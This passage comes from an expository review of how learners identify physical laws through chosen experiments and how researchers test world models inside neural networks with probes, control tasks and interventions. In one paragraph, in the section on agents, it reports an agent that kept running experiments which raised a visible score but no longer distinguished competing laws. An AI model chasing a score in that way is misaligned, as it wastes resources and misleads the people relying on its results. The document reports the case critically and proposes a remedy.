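Suppose the sensor that reads the radius has a random Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best rule is to pick the law whose prediction is nearer to the reading, and it fails when the error exceeds half the gap in the wrong direction. Averaging $n$ releases divides the typical error by $\sqrt n$, so the probability of picking the wrong law is

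$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt n\times0.138}{2\times0.1}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 25 per cent after one release and 2 per cent after nine. Watching the circular orbit again leaves it at 50 per cent however often one does it.

The choice of release matters a great deal, as Yuan and Liu's calculations show:

| Radius at release | Time of reading | Gap between predictions | Releases needed for 1% error |
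|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |

If the object is released from a radius of about 1.031, the gravity-like and spring-like laws predict the same position at time 0.6. Repeating that reading can never tell the laws apart, even though the object takes a different path under each. From radius 1, the gravity-like law brings the object further in by time 0.6, because its pull strengthens on the way down. From radius 1.1, the spring-like law brings it further in, so the two predictions match at a radius in between. Adding a reading at time 0.3 separates the laws in principle, but the gap between the predictions is so small that reaching 1 per cent error takes 22,772 releases, which makes the experiment useless in practice.

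### What a set of experiments can decide

Yuan and Liu's general result concerns a learner with a list of permitted experiments and a family of candidate laws, each of which gives the rate of change at every state in some stated region. The learner can recover the law uniformly if, for any tolerance, some finite number of experiments brings the expected error below it, whichever law in the family is true. They prove that this is possible exactly when, for every pair of different laws, some permitted experiment gives different average readings.

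In one direction, if two laws agree on every permitted experiment, no learner can guarantee an error smaller than half the distance between them. The other direction requires the family of laws to be compact, which means roughly that a finite number of representatives come close to every member. A finite set of experiments then separates all pairs that differ by more than the tolerance. The learner repeats these experiments and returns the representative whose predictions best match the average results. The number of representatives may be extremely large, so the proof shows that the data suffice but doesn't give a practical way to use them.

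The candidates in this theorem include the sensor as well as the law, and an unknown sensor creates another ambiguity. Suppose a motor pushes a cart, and we don't know the motor's strength or the position sensor's scale. If the motor is twice as strong as we think and the sensor reports half as much per metre, every reading stays the same. Trying more motor commands doesn't help, because each one moves the cart twice as far and the sensor halves the result. Putting the cart at a known position and reading the sensor distinguishes the two possibilities.

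In Yuan and Liu's simulation of a system like this, the squared error in the law stayed at 0.0076 without such a reference, however large the budget, but fell to 0.0000025 with 1,024 reference readings. The predictions of future sensor readings were equally good in both cases, so no one could have detected the problem from prediction error.

A pendulum offers a way round this if a known law supplies the scale. Wide swings take longer than narrow ones, so someone who already knows that the law contains $\sin\theta$ can work out the true amplitude from the increase in the period, without measuring the angle directly. But in a second family that Yuan and Liu describe, the strength of the nonlinear term is also unknown, and it can change together with the motor and the sensor so that every reading stays the same.

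They also calculate what accuracy costs when almost nothing is known about the shape of the law, except that it is bounded and has limited steepness. Take a law in one variable. Each experiment sets the variable to a chosen value, waits briefly, reads it again, and estimates the speed from the change. Halving the error takes:

- twice as many starting values, because the law can vary between them;
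- half the waiting time, because the speed changes along the way;
- 16 times as many repeats, because the change to be measured is now half as large and the estimated speed has to be twice as accurate.

The number of runs therefore rises by a factor of 32. With a sensor that reads the speed directly, halving the error takes twice as many starting values and four times as many repeats, so the number of runs rises by a factor of 8. With $d$ variables, counting both states and actions, the factors are $2^{d+4}$ and $2^{d+2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is the squared error, the number of runs grows as $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)/2}$ respectively. Yuan and Liu prove that no choice among these experiments improves on either rate in the worst case. For an arbitrary law in two variables, halving the error takes 64 times as many runs even when the sensor reads both variables. This is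 a strong practical reason to assume something about the form of a law, provided that the assumption is right.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

Language models can now run this kind of investigation by themselves in simulation. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests them in 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, such as forces that reverse periodically or particles that the model cannot see. The model places test particles, receives their noisy trajectories, and then submits a law and an explanation in words. The best of eleven models passed about half the worlds, and failures were concentrated in worlds where the model had to find something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

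Some of those failures may be due more to the test than to the models. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) found two worlds in which the top mark for explanation required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. All 15 entries that predicted accurately in these worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could make the required distinction.

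Their own system calculates how nudging each parameter of the proposed law changes every prediction. If some combination of nudges changes no prediction, the data cannot determine that combination. For example, when a force depends on an overall strength multiplied by the charges of two bodies, doubling the strength and halving one charge leaves the force unchanged. The program then checks whether any experiment of the same kind could determine the combination. A stalled agent can then learn whether to search harder, run a better experiment of the same kind, or switch to another kind. For one published model of how a drug moves through the body, the program found that no experiment with oral doses alone could determine the parameters, and it recommended adding an intravenous dose, as pharmacologists already do.

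This works well for parameters in a proposed law. But the calculation is local, so it can miss a very different set of values that fits equally well, and it assumes the form of the law is correct. When the program can't do the algebra exactly, its result also depends on a sample of possible experiments.

Agents can also keep experimenting after the question is settled. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes a run in which an agent wrote down a force law, then kept collecting trajectories that raised a visible score but no longer separated any competing laws. The paper proposes making the agent state, before each resource-intensive experiment, which laws the experiment is meant to distinguish.

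In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents working in a real laboratory planned to test a calibration law by predicting four withheld measurements. Their first design included so many nearby measurements that ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same four results. The principal investigator rejected that design, and the agents found one in which the law and interpolation gave different predictions.

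### One photograph, several scenes

Vision has its own version of the circular orbit. A corridor seen through a doorway, the same corridor in a mirror and a picture of it on a screen can all produce the same photograph. The first physical surface, meaning the nearest surface along the line of sight that would stop a probe, is different in each case: the far walls and floor, the glass of the mirror, or the screen. Networks that estimate depth from a single image often place the surface behind the glass or inside the picture. Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026), in *Less Than Meets the Eye*, ask when moving the camera can settle the matter. Their system, Intervene3D, works as follows:

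1. It starts from one image and an estimate of its depth, and considers up to four explanations: an open view, a flat panel, a flat mirror and a clear pane of glass.
2. For each explanation and each available camera motion, it calculates where the points in the image would move. In the simulations there are 33 options, made up of shifts of 5 to 30 centimetres, turns of 5 or 10 degrees, and staying still.
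3. It measures the separability of each pair of explanations under each motion, which is the typical distance in pixels between the two predictions, plus a penalty for points that only one of them makes visible.
4. It chooses a motion, compares the new image with the predictions, and drops the explanations that fit badly.
5. If two explanations remain that no available motion could separate by at least one pixel, it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer.

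A panel is usually the easiest to detect. By the formula $fB/Z$ from the pedestrian example, when the camera shifts sideways, points at different depths in a real corridor move relative to one another, while points on a flat panel move together. With a focal length of 320 pixels, points at 2 and 4 metres move apart by one pixel after a shift of 1.25 centimetres. Points at 2 and 2.02 metres move apart by the same amount only after a shift of 63 centimetres, which is beyond the simulated camera's range.

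Mirrors are a harder case, because the scene in a flat mirror moves exactly as it would if seen through an opening of the same shape. The only difference is that the camera or its operator may appear in the mirror. A plain pane of glass is harder still, since in the simplest model it does not change how the scene moves.

Step 4 uses a maximin rule to choose the motion. It scores each motion by the smallest separation it produces between any two explanations, then picks the motion with the highest score. Suppose one motion separates the three pairs of explanations by 10, 10 and 0.3 pixels, and another separates them by 3, 3 and 2. Maximin picks the second motion, which can distinguish all three pairs, whereas a rule that adds up the separations would pick the first and leave one pair undecided.

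Karim and colleagues tested this on simulated scenes with three explanations (open view, panel and mirror) whose first images agree to within a trillionth of a pixel. A classifier that saw only the first image was right a third of the time, which is chance. With exact image points, every rule below was correct whenever it answered:

| How the system chose its motion | Scenes answered | Abstained although some motion would have decided |
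|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 61.0% | 3.0% |
| Largest sum | 43.1% | 30.9% |
| Largest shift | 39.6% | 36.7% |
| At random | 20.9% | 67.2% |

No motion in the set could resolve about 37 per cent of the scenes. Some of these contained a screen that redraws its picture as the viewer moves, and others a mirror in which the operator never comes into view. When the team switched abstention off (using the rule with the largest sum), the system gave confident answers on 76.4 per cent of the unresolvable scenes, compared with none when abstention was on. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the zero is less impressive than it looks, because the same calculation determines both which scenes count as unresolvable and when the system abstains. A better test breaks this link by adding noise to the image points. The system still gave no confident answers on unresolvable scenes, and 99.6 per cent of its answers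 were right.

Whether the system has to abstain depends on which explanations it considers. When the team added the perfectly clear pane of glass, the system had to abstain on every open view, because no motion could rule the pane out. With a more realistic pane that faintly reflects the operator, some motion could identify 48 per cent of the open views. But because this pane reflects, as a mirror does, the share of mirrors that some motion could identify fell from 69 to 25 per cent.

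### Results with real cameras

One test with real camera motion used other researchers' photographs of printed sheets and posters, taken from several positions, so the system chose among existing pictures instead of steering a camera. It considered only two explanations, an open view or a flat panel. Across twelve depth networks, one motion reduced the median error in the surface's position from 4.35 to 2.98 per cent, but made the answer worse in 9.3 per cent of cases.

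The system was much less reliable at identifying the correct explanation. Where the two explanations put the surface in clearly different places, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. Every region in this test was a flat picture, so a program that always answered "flat" would have scored 100 per cent. A fairer comparison is with an object detector that flattens every region it recognises as a panel. The detector's median error was almost the same as the system's, at 3.00 per cent, but it made the depth network's estimate worse in 25.8 per cent of cases. Checking a second view therefore helps mainly by making the system less likely to worsen estimates that were already right.

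Karim and colleagues also filmed one monitor and one wall mirror with a hand-held camera that carried a small light, whose reflection would identify the mirror. Using maximin to choose motions, the system was correct in 90.2 per cent of cases for the monitor and 87.7 per cent for the mirror. On the mirror, accuracy was 33.3 per cent with a random motion, 55.6 per cent with the largest motion, and 86.4 per cent when the motion was chosen by the largest sum. Maximin's advantage over the sum was large in simulation but slight here.

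Abstention was more clearly useful on indoor videos with 1,433 mirror regions and no usable reflection of the operator. The theory predicts that motion cannot distinguish these mirrors from openings, and the system abstained in 75.8 per cent of cases. Answers that were more than 10 per cent out fell from 35.3 per cent of cases to 5.0 per cent, entirely because the system abstained. A robot crossing the room would still need to locate the glass, perhaps by touch or ultrasound, but the abstention would at least indicate that this check was needed.

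### When the true explanation is not on the list

All these guarantees assume that one of the listed explanations is true. Suppose the pull towards the centre actually falls as $1/r$. This law also gives an acceleration of 1 at radius 1, so it produces the same circular orbit. An object released at radius 2 accelerates at 1/2 and is at radius 1.960 after a time of 0.4. The gravity-like law predicts 1.980 and the spring-like law 1.842, so a test that compares only those two favours the gravity-like law. More releases make this wrong result more likely and lower the calculated error rate. After 100 releases, the test will select the gravity-like law almost every time, and the formula for its error rate will give less than one in a billion.

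An adequacy test guards against this by checking whether even the best explanation fits well enough. In this case, the average reading would be 0.020 away from the gravity-like prediction. After 100 releases, the typical error of the average is 0.010, so the misfit is twice the typical error, which is suspicious. After 400 releases, it is four times the typical error and hard to dismiss. The test takes almost no extra work because it uses the same readings.

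Intervene3D's adequacy test makes the system abstain when the best explanation misses the new image by more than two pixels. Karim and colleagues tried it on objects that fit none of the four explanations. For strongly curved mirrors, it cut wrong answers from 56.8 to 12.4 per cent of scenes. About half of these mirrors already showed the operator in the first image, which probably made them easier to catch. For a group of gently curved mirrors, curved screens and water-like surfaces, it cut wrong answers only from 62.5 to 49.1 per cent. It flagged just 4.2 per cent of the water-like surfaces, because one of the four explanations, usually the mirror, fitted nearly all the rest of these surfaces to within two pixels. Tightening the threshold wouldn't help much, since the typical misfit was 0.18 pixels, less than the noise in a realistic image.

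The other remedy is to add more possible explanations to the list. When the team added a curved mirror with exactly the right curvature, every answer on curved mirrors was correct. When they used a standard curvature instead, the answer was wrong for 43 per cent of these scenes. A list can therefore contain the right kind of object and still lack the true explanation.

Something similar happened with real photographs of monitors that filled the picture. "Flat panel" was on the list, but the system inferred the panel's position from its surroundings, and these monitors stood in front of the wall. The panel explanation therefore predicted the wrong motion, and only 2.5 per cent of the system's answers named the panel. The team had not applied the adequacy test to real images.

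Gaps between listed values are easier to deal with. Yuan and Liu simulated mixtures of their gravity-like and spring-like laws, with a decoder that could choose only from a fixed set of mixtures. With 17 mixtures, even 16,384 releases left an error that more data could hardly reduce. With 257 mixtures, the squared error was about 40 times smaller. But Yuan and Liu assume in their theorems that the true law belongs to the family, and say that a wrongly specified family needs a separate analysis.

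### Does a learner have to act?

Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On Binding Objects to Symbols*, argue that a learner can identify physical objects only if it controls its sensors, and that it must go on checking even then. They were concerned with fakes, and with whether a computer can tie a real person to one digital identity when software can generate convincing images. Their argument runs:

1. The concept of a physical object is fixed by all the observations that sensors could ever make of it. Two objects that would produce the same observations for ever are indistinguishable.
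2. One can put the possible objects in a numbered list, since a finite object contains a finite amount of information.
3. A learner that always guesses the first object on the list that fits all its data will eventually settle on the right one, provided that the data rule out every earlier candidate. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967.
4. A passive camera cannot ensure that it gets such data. The object may stay hidden behind something else, or too far away to fill a pixel.
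5. A learner that controls its viewpoint and the lighting can go round the obstacle, come closer, and average out noise.
6. An active learner can therefore identify an object in finite time.
7. It cannot know that it has done so, because another candidate may agree with everything so far and differ in the next observation. It therefore has to keep testing.

Premise 4 is true but supports less than it seems to. Astronomers never released a planet from rest, yet they can easily reject the spring-like law. Under that law every planet would take the same time to orbit the Sun, whereas Mercury takes 88 days and Saturn 29 years. Observation was enough here because the planets already orbit at different distances. Achille and Soatto accept that observations suffice if they cover enough cases, whoever arranged them. Acting is usually the fastest and most dependable way to get decisive evidence, but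 it is not strictly necessary.

When the learner can act also matters. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents trained only by imitating recorded experts can learn how to experiment, and can then discover causal links that never appeared in their training data. They must still be able to intervene when they encounter a new system. This is compatible with Achille and Soatto's argument, but it rules out the stronger reading that a model trained on passive data can never learn to find causes.

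The formal version of step 6 is too strong. Achille and Soatto state that one finite series of actions can distinguish all the objects in a collection, even an infinite one. But any finite series of digital pictures has only finitely many possible outcomes, so it can't distinguish infinitely many objects. Gold's result supports a weaker claim, that each object can be distinguished in some finite time, but no single time limit covers them all. Yuan and Liu avoid this problem by seeking the law only to within a tolerance and assuming a compact family. Gold's method is also hopelessly slow, as Achille and Soatto acknowledge, so it shows what is possible in principle but reveals little about networks.

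They make an exception for sound. Sounds add together, so in their model a learner that emits a sound hears what it would have heard anyway plus its own sound, and gains nothing. But the model treats echoes as noise, and bats use echoes to locate moths, so the exception seems to come from this simplification rather than from sound itself.

The conclusion about continued testing is the most useful part, but it should not be read as a demand for certainty. Someone who needs to choose between the two laws of attraction with a 1 per cent risk of error can stop after twelve releases from radius 2, provided that one of the two laws is true. More releases from radius 2 would not expose a third law that predicts the same fall from there, so any further releases are better made from radii that nobody has tried.

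## Reading a quantity from a model and showing that the model uses it

Releasing an object from a new radius tests which law the object obeys. Researchers also have to experiment on the trained model to find out whether it contains that law, or even the radius. They usually start with a probe. If the probe succeeds, they change the model's internal state and see what happens to the output.

### How a linear probe works

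Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted the best-known spatial probes. They gave 39,585 place names, one at a time, to the language model Llama-2 and recorded the activations (the internal numbers) of one layer at the end of each name. Let $A$ be the table of activations, with a row for each name, and $Y$ the table of true latitudes and longitudes. A ridge probe is the set of weights $W$ that minimises

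$$\lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

The second term penalises large weights. The model itself stays frozen, although some researchers think that fine-tuning it is a better test. The usual score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

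The probe has to be scored on names it was not fitted to. The largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 activations per name. With about 32,000 names to fit, an unpenalised probe would explain about a quarter of the variance (8,192/32,000) even if the targets were pure noise. On new names, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 for this model, and a small neural-network probe reached 0.93.

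### What else can produce a high score

A probe may succeed because the input already contains the quantity in an easily readable form. A single frame fixes the pendulum's angle, so a flexible probe can compute the angle from the pixels without any model. Fitting the same probe to the raw input and to an untrained copy of the network with random weights provides two baselines. Random weights scramble information but often preserve most of it, so only improvement over these baselines is evidence of learning.

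The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on an early language model, ELMo, with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

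| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scores a tenth of a point higher on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random labels easy to learn. In Hewitt and Liang's results, ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on the real task but had lower selectivity, which they thought might be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation.

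Random labels need some care when the target is a location. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the targets at random among the examples and fitted the probe again. If each city appears only once, training on shuffled cities cannot help a probe with new ones, so any probe will predict the shuffled targets of new cities poorly. A harder control preserves the structure that the probe may be exploiting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this by giving all states from the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label. For place names, one could move each country, with all its towns, to a random spot on the globe. A probe that predicted these fictitious locations as well as the real ones would only be detecting which country a place is in.

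*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as showing that the representation encodes the property. The place names show why this inference is too strong.

### Coordinates without a map

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the problem of countries. Suppose a model has one feature for each country but no information about where countries are. A probe can still give good latitudes by multiplying each feature by the latitude of that country's centre and adding up the results, but the geographic information will have come from the labels used to fit the probe.

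Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probe by leaving out one country at a time when fitting it. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model had learned the location feature explicitly.

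Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis without a language model. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers, computed once from the words that tend to appear near a given word. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name. These are the results for the places that have such a vector:

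| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed that country's average coordinates, would get an $R^2$ of about 0.96. An $R^2$ of 0.9 on a world map therefore doesn't show that a model represents Milan as north of Naples. Some of the clues to location in the word vectors are easy to recognise. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

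When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average, including Llama-2 ($R^2$ of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude). If the activations were a flat copy of the map, three places would be enough to determine the conversion to latitude and longitude, and that conversion would also work for the missing continent. The failure counts against a flat copy, but it doesn't rule out a map on a curved surface, or one mixed with thousands of other features that a probe can use instead.

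Barenholtz does not conclude that language models have no map. The comparison favours the article vectors, because each one is already tied to a particular place, while with Llama-2 the place must be inferred from the name. Llama-2's typical error is still less than a third as large. But the probe score does not support Gurnee and Tegmark's inference that the model has learned more than "superficial statistics", since statistics about neighbouring words evidently contain a good deal of geography.

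Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on single neurons. Fixing one neuron at different values changed the decade that a model gave for a famous song, film or book. Setting another neuron to zero hurt predictions of some words more than others, and the word was "Europe" in five of the ten worst cases. The second result shows that the model makes some use of information about regions, which it could have without any coordinates.

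### A taxi in Manhattan

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW". The best model made legal moves 99 per cent of the time. But the street map the team reconstructed from its output was full of impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

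In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged this model's activations for each intersection over many rides, taking them when the taxi was there, and then subtracted the overall average. From these features, a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not been fitted to with an $R^2$ of 0.988. For a network of the same design with random weights, the figures were 0.534 and 0.474.

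The random network probably does this well because of its input, which includes each ride's origin and destination. The training rides are short, so both are usually near the taxi's current intersection. Neighbouring intersections therefore get similar averages even before training. Without this baseline, one would credit training with the whole 0.988.

To test whether the model uses its record of the taxi's position, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi:

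1. They chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination but needing different moves to reach it.
2. They ran the model on a ride that ended at the first intersection.
3. In one layer, they subtracted the feature for the first intersection and added the feature for the second.
4. They checked whether the model's next move was the one that reaches the destination from the second.

It was in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used the features of random intersections and 0 per cent without an edit.

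This shows that the model uses the identity of the intersection. But a feature can identify an intersection, and the model can look up the legal moves from it, without needing the intersection's coordinates. Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model makes any causal use of the coordinates.

Interventions on the activations show that the model uses the direction of the destination. Two dimensions of the activations form a "goal compass". Setting it to a chosen bearing made the taxi go that way, with a median error of 18 degrees after up to 12 moves. Removing it left nearly all moves legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing a random pair of dimensions changed nothing. One could test the coordinates similarly, by moving an intersection's feature slightly along the probe's latitude direction and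 checking whether the compass turns by the angle that geometry predicts.

The reconstructed map looked so bad because, on long rides of a kind that is rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the features of other intersections interfere with it. The model then sometimes makes a move that would be legal at another intersection. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of these rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The model therefore made illegal moves despite having a good internal map, so its output was a poor guide to that map.

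What a model uses also depends on its training. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small transformers on walks through 4-by-4 grids and then erased the model's record of past directions at successive layers. A model trained on random walks failed to complete long loops when they erased the record at an early layer, but always succeeded when they erased it at the eighth of its twelve layers or later. By then the model had apparently moved the information it needed into a representation of position, and a probe could read the coordinates there with an $R^2$ of about 0.93. Models trained to produce shortest paths depended on the record of directions throughout.

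### Steering answers about space

General-purpose models are harder to study because nobody designed their training around a map. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, examined 11 models that answer questions about pictures. They placed images of objects at the 16 positions of a 4-by-4 grid, recorded the activations at the word for each object, and averaged over the objects to get one vector for each position. They then added vectors chosen to reverse the model's answer about which of two objects in a photograph was on the left. This changed the preferred answer in a median of 64.6 per cent of cases, but noise vectors of the same length changed it in 29.5 per cent, so a large enough disturbance of any kind could produce nearly half of the apparent success rate.

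*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the same kind of control, with random directions scaled to the size of the real edit. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a random edit changes very little along the direction of interest. But it may also change very little along any other direction that the model uses. The taxi model's intersection features lie mostly in 244 of 1,600 dimensions, where a random vector has only about 15 per cent of its squared length, so the feature of a wrong intersection is a much stricter control.

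Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered a language model by adding a vector just before it answered questions about where an object was. They counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the correct word. The success rate was 74.3 per cent overall, but it varied by direction: 100 per cent for "above", "below" and "left", 79 per cent for "right", 62 per cent for "in front" and 5 per cent for "behind". An edit that only made the word "above" more likely would pass this test without changing the model's representation of the scene. Asking which object would get wet first in the rain would be more informative, because the answer depends on the arrangement but doesn't contain the word "above".

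An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, found that positions could be read only weakly from two families of language models, with an $R^2$ of about 0.4 at best, mostly in middle layers. For the direction in which someone is facing after a series of turns, the $R^2$ was about zero. Yet they report that removing a few internal features cut accuracy on this task by 29 per cent. This is thin evidence that the model was using anything, let alone a direction that could not be read from it, because no model got more than 28 per cent of these questions right. The cut must therefore be relative. On 200 questions, the number of correct answers would fall from about 56 to 40, while guessing would give about 50 if there were four options.

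### A conserved quantity in a model of the pendulum

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, combined most of these controls in a study of the frictionless pendulum. The world model was DreamerV3, which keeps an internal state and updates it at every frame. Engineers can build conservation of energy into a network by design, but DreamerV3 has no such constraint. Bao trained three copies on 204 simulated clips of 120 frames, without labels or actions, and then froze them. The search for a conserved quantity went as follows:

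1. Run the model on 52 other clips and keep the 12 directions in which its state varies most.
2. Form every product of up to four of these 12 coordinates, which gives 1,819 terms. A candidate $C$ is any weighted sum of them.
3. Divide the average variance of $C$ within a clip by its total variance. The result is near 0 for a quantity like energy, which stays constant during a clip but differs between clips.
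4. Find the weights with the smallest ratios, which takes a single matrix calculation.
5. Among combinations of the eight best candidates, choose the one that best fits the model's own next step.

The last step is needed because constancy alone doesn't identify a unique quantity. If the energy $E$ is constant, so is $E^2$. In mechanics, a conserved quantity also generates the motion, so Bao looked for a $C$ whose gradient gives the model's one-step change $F$ through $F\approx B\nabla C$. The matrix $B$ is antisymmetric ($B^\top=-B$), so the motion $B\nabla C$ never changes $C$.

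Bao only then compared the result with the true energy, $E=\dot\theta^2/6+5\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is measured from the upright position. The correlations were 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975.

Some untrained models also score highly, which weakens the evidence from those figures. The same search on six copies with random weights gave correlations from 0.170 to 0.908, and four of the six passed the threshold of 0.7 that Bao had carried over from earlier work. Energy is essentially the only quantity that stays constant within each clip and differs between clips, so the search can find it in any network that passes on the angle and velocity. Bao relies more on how closely the trained copies agree than on how high they score, which seems right, although three trained copies is a small sample.

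As the next control, Bao trained three more copies on a lightly damped pendulum. Every damped swing ends in the same state of rest, so any continuous quantity that stays constant along each swing must have the same value everywhere. As expected, the search found nothing. The correlations with energy were at most 0.09, and the ratio in step 3 was above 0.98 on held-out data, compared with 0.012 or less for the models trained without friction.

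This shows that the search does not produce conserved quantities from nothing. It is weaker evidence about the model's own dynamics, because the model received a new real frame at every step of these clips. The filmed pendulum conserves energy, so a network that only tracks the pendulum's motion in the film will contain a nearly constant $C$, even if it would predict the next swing badly on its own. Step 5 does involve the model's own prediction, but it mattered little, since the search still recovered energy with a correlation of 0.950 without it.

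The evidence for use therefore rests on an intervention. Bao let the models run for 50 steps without seeing any frames, and $C$ began to drift. At each step, Bao then pushed the model's coordinates $z$ back towards the starting value $C_0$:

$$z\leftarrow z-\alpha\,(C(z)-C_0)\,\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\lVert\nabla C(z)\rVert^2}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ this would remove the whole drift, to a first approximation. At the strongest setting Bao used, $\alpha=0.4$, the results were:

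| Quantity held constant | Change in rollout error |
|---|---|
| The model's own $C$, three frictionless models | −2.9%, −3.3% and −3.5% |
| Random polynomials, 20 on each of the three models | Median +53.9%; 7 of 60 reduced the error |
| The model's own $C$, damped models | +0.5% |

All seven random corrections that helped were on the same model. On that model, three of the 20 random corrections did better than the model's own $C$ over the range of settings, and the best cut the error by 21.9 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for $C$. Bao does not know why this model differs and says that the effect was specific to the conserved quantity in only two of the three models.

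The random polynomials are also a fairly weak comparison. A random polynomial is not conserved, so holding it constant, like holding the angle constant while the pendulum swings, would usually increase the error whether or not the model used energy. A stronger comparison would pull the state back towards the region where states from real clips lie, without reference to energy. If that also cut the error by 3 per cent, the improvement would not be specific to energy. The third model makes this a real possibility.

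The result is also limited because Bao fitted $C$ and measured the improvement on the same 52 clips, and scored the rollouts by pixel error, which Chen and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to whether a pendulum is in the right place. Even so, the experiment provides evidence, which no probe could, that drift in an energy-like quantity contributes to the error in at least two models, although about 97 per cent of the error remained after the correction. It doesn't show that the model stores energy as such. Energy is a function of angle and velocity, so correcting the energy would also improve a model that tracked only those two.

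### What a successful intervention proves

If an edit changes the output as predicted and comparable edits do not, then the later parts of the model respond to the edited activations, at least on the inputs tested. Showing that the model normally relies on those activations requires a separate test, which removes the information instead of adding to it. The taxi's compass passed both tests.

The size of the response matters too. When there are only two possible answers, many disturbances will flip one into the other, as Kang and colleagues' noise did. An arbitrary disturbance is much less likely to turn a taxi to within 18 degrees of a chosen bearing, or to shift a generated frequency by about the right amount, which Wang and colleagues achieved with their model of masses on springs.

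A result may not carry over to other inputs. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an edit along a direction that normally pushes a model towards answering "yes". After a long conversation about chakras, the same edit had the opposite effect on questions about chakras. Tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed this.

Use also doesn't make a representation correct, as the spring model's colour rule showed.

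A failed intervention proves less than a successful one, because the experimenter may have picked the wrong direction or the model may reach the same answer another way. Beckmann and colleagues also tried teleporting the taxi with directions taken from a linear probe that identified the current intersection with 98 per cent accuracy. These edits worked at most 59 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the simple averages, so a direction can be accurate for reading a quantity but much less reliable for changing it.

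## Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Besides probing or editing a trained model, researchers can train it on a few examples of a new task and see how it generalizes to other cases. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with a transformer that predicts the orbits of planets. They concluded that it predicts orbits very accurately but has not learned Newton's law of gravitation. In February 2026, one team attributed this result to how the transformer received its data, and another attributed it to the test.

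Vafa and colleagues compare their transformer with Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move on ellipses with the Sun at one focus. The ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton later derived them from the force of gravity, and his law of gravitation also explains the tides and falling objects.

### The orbits

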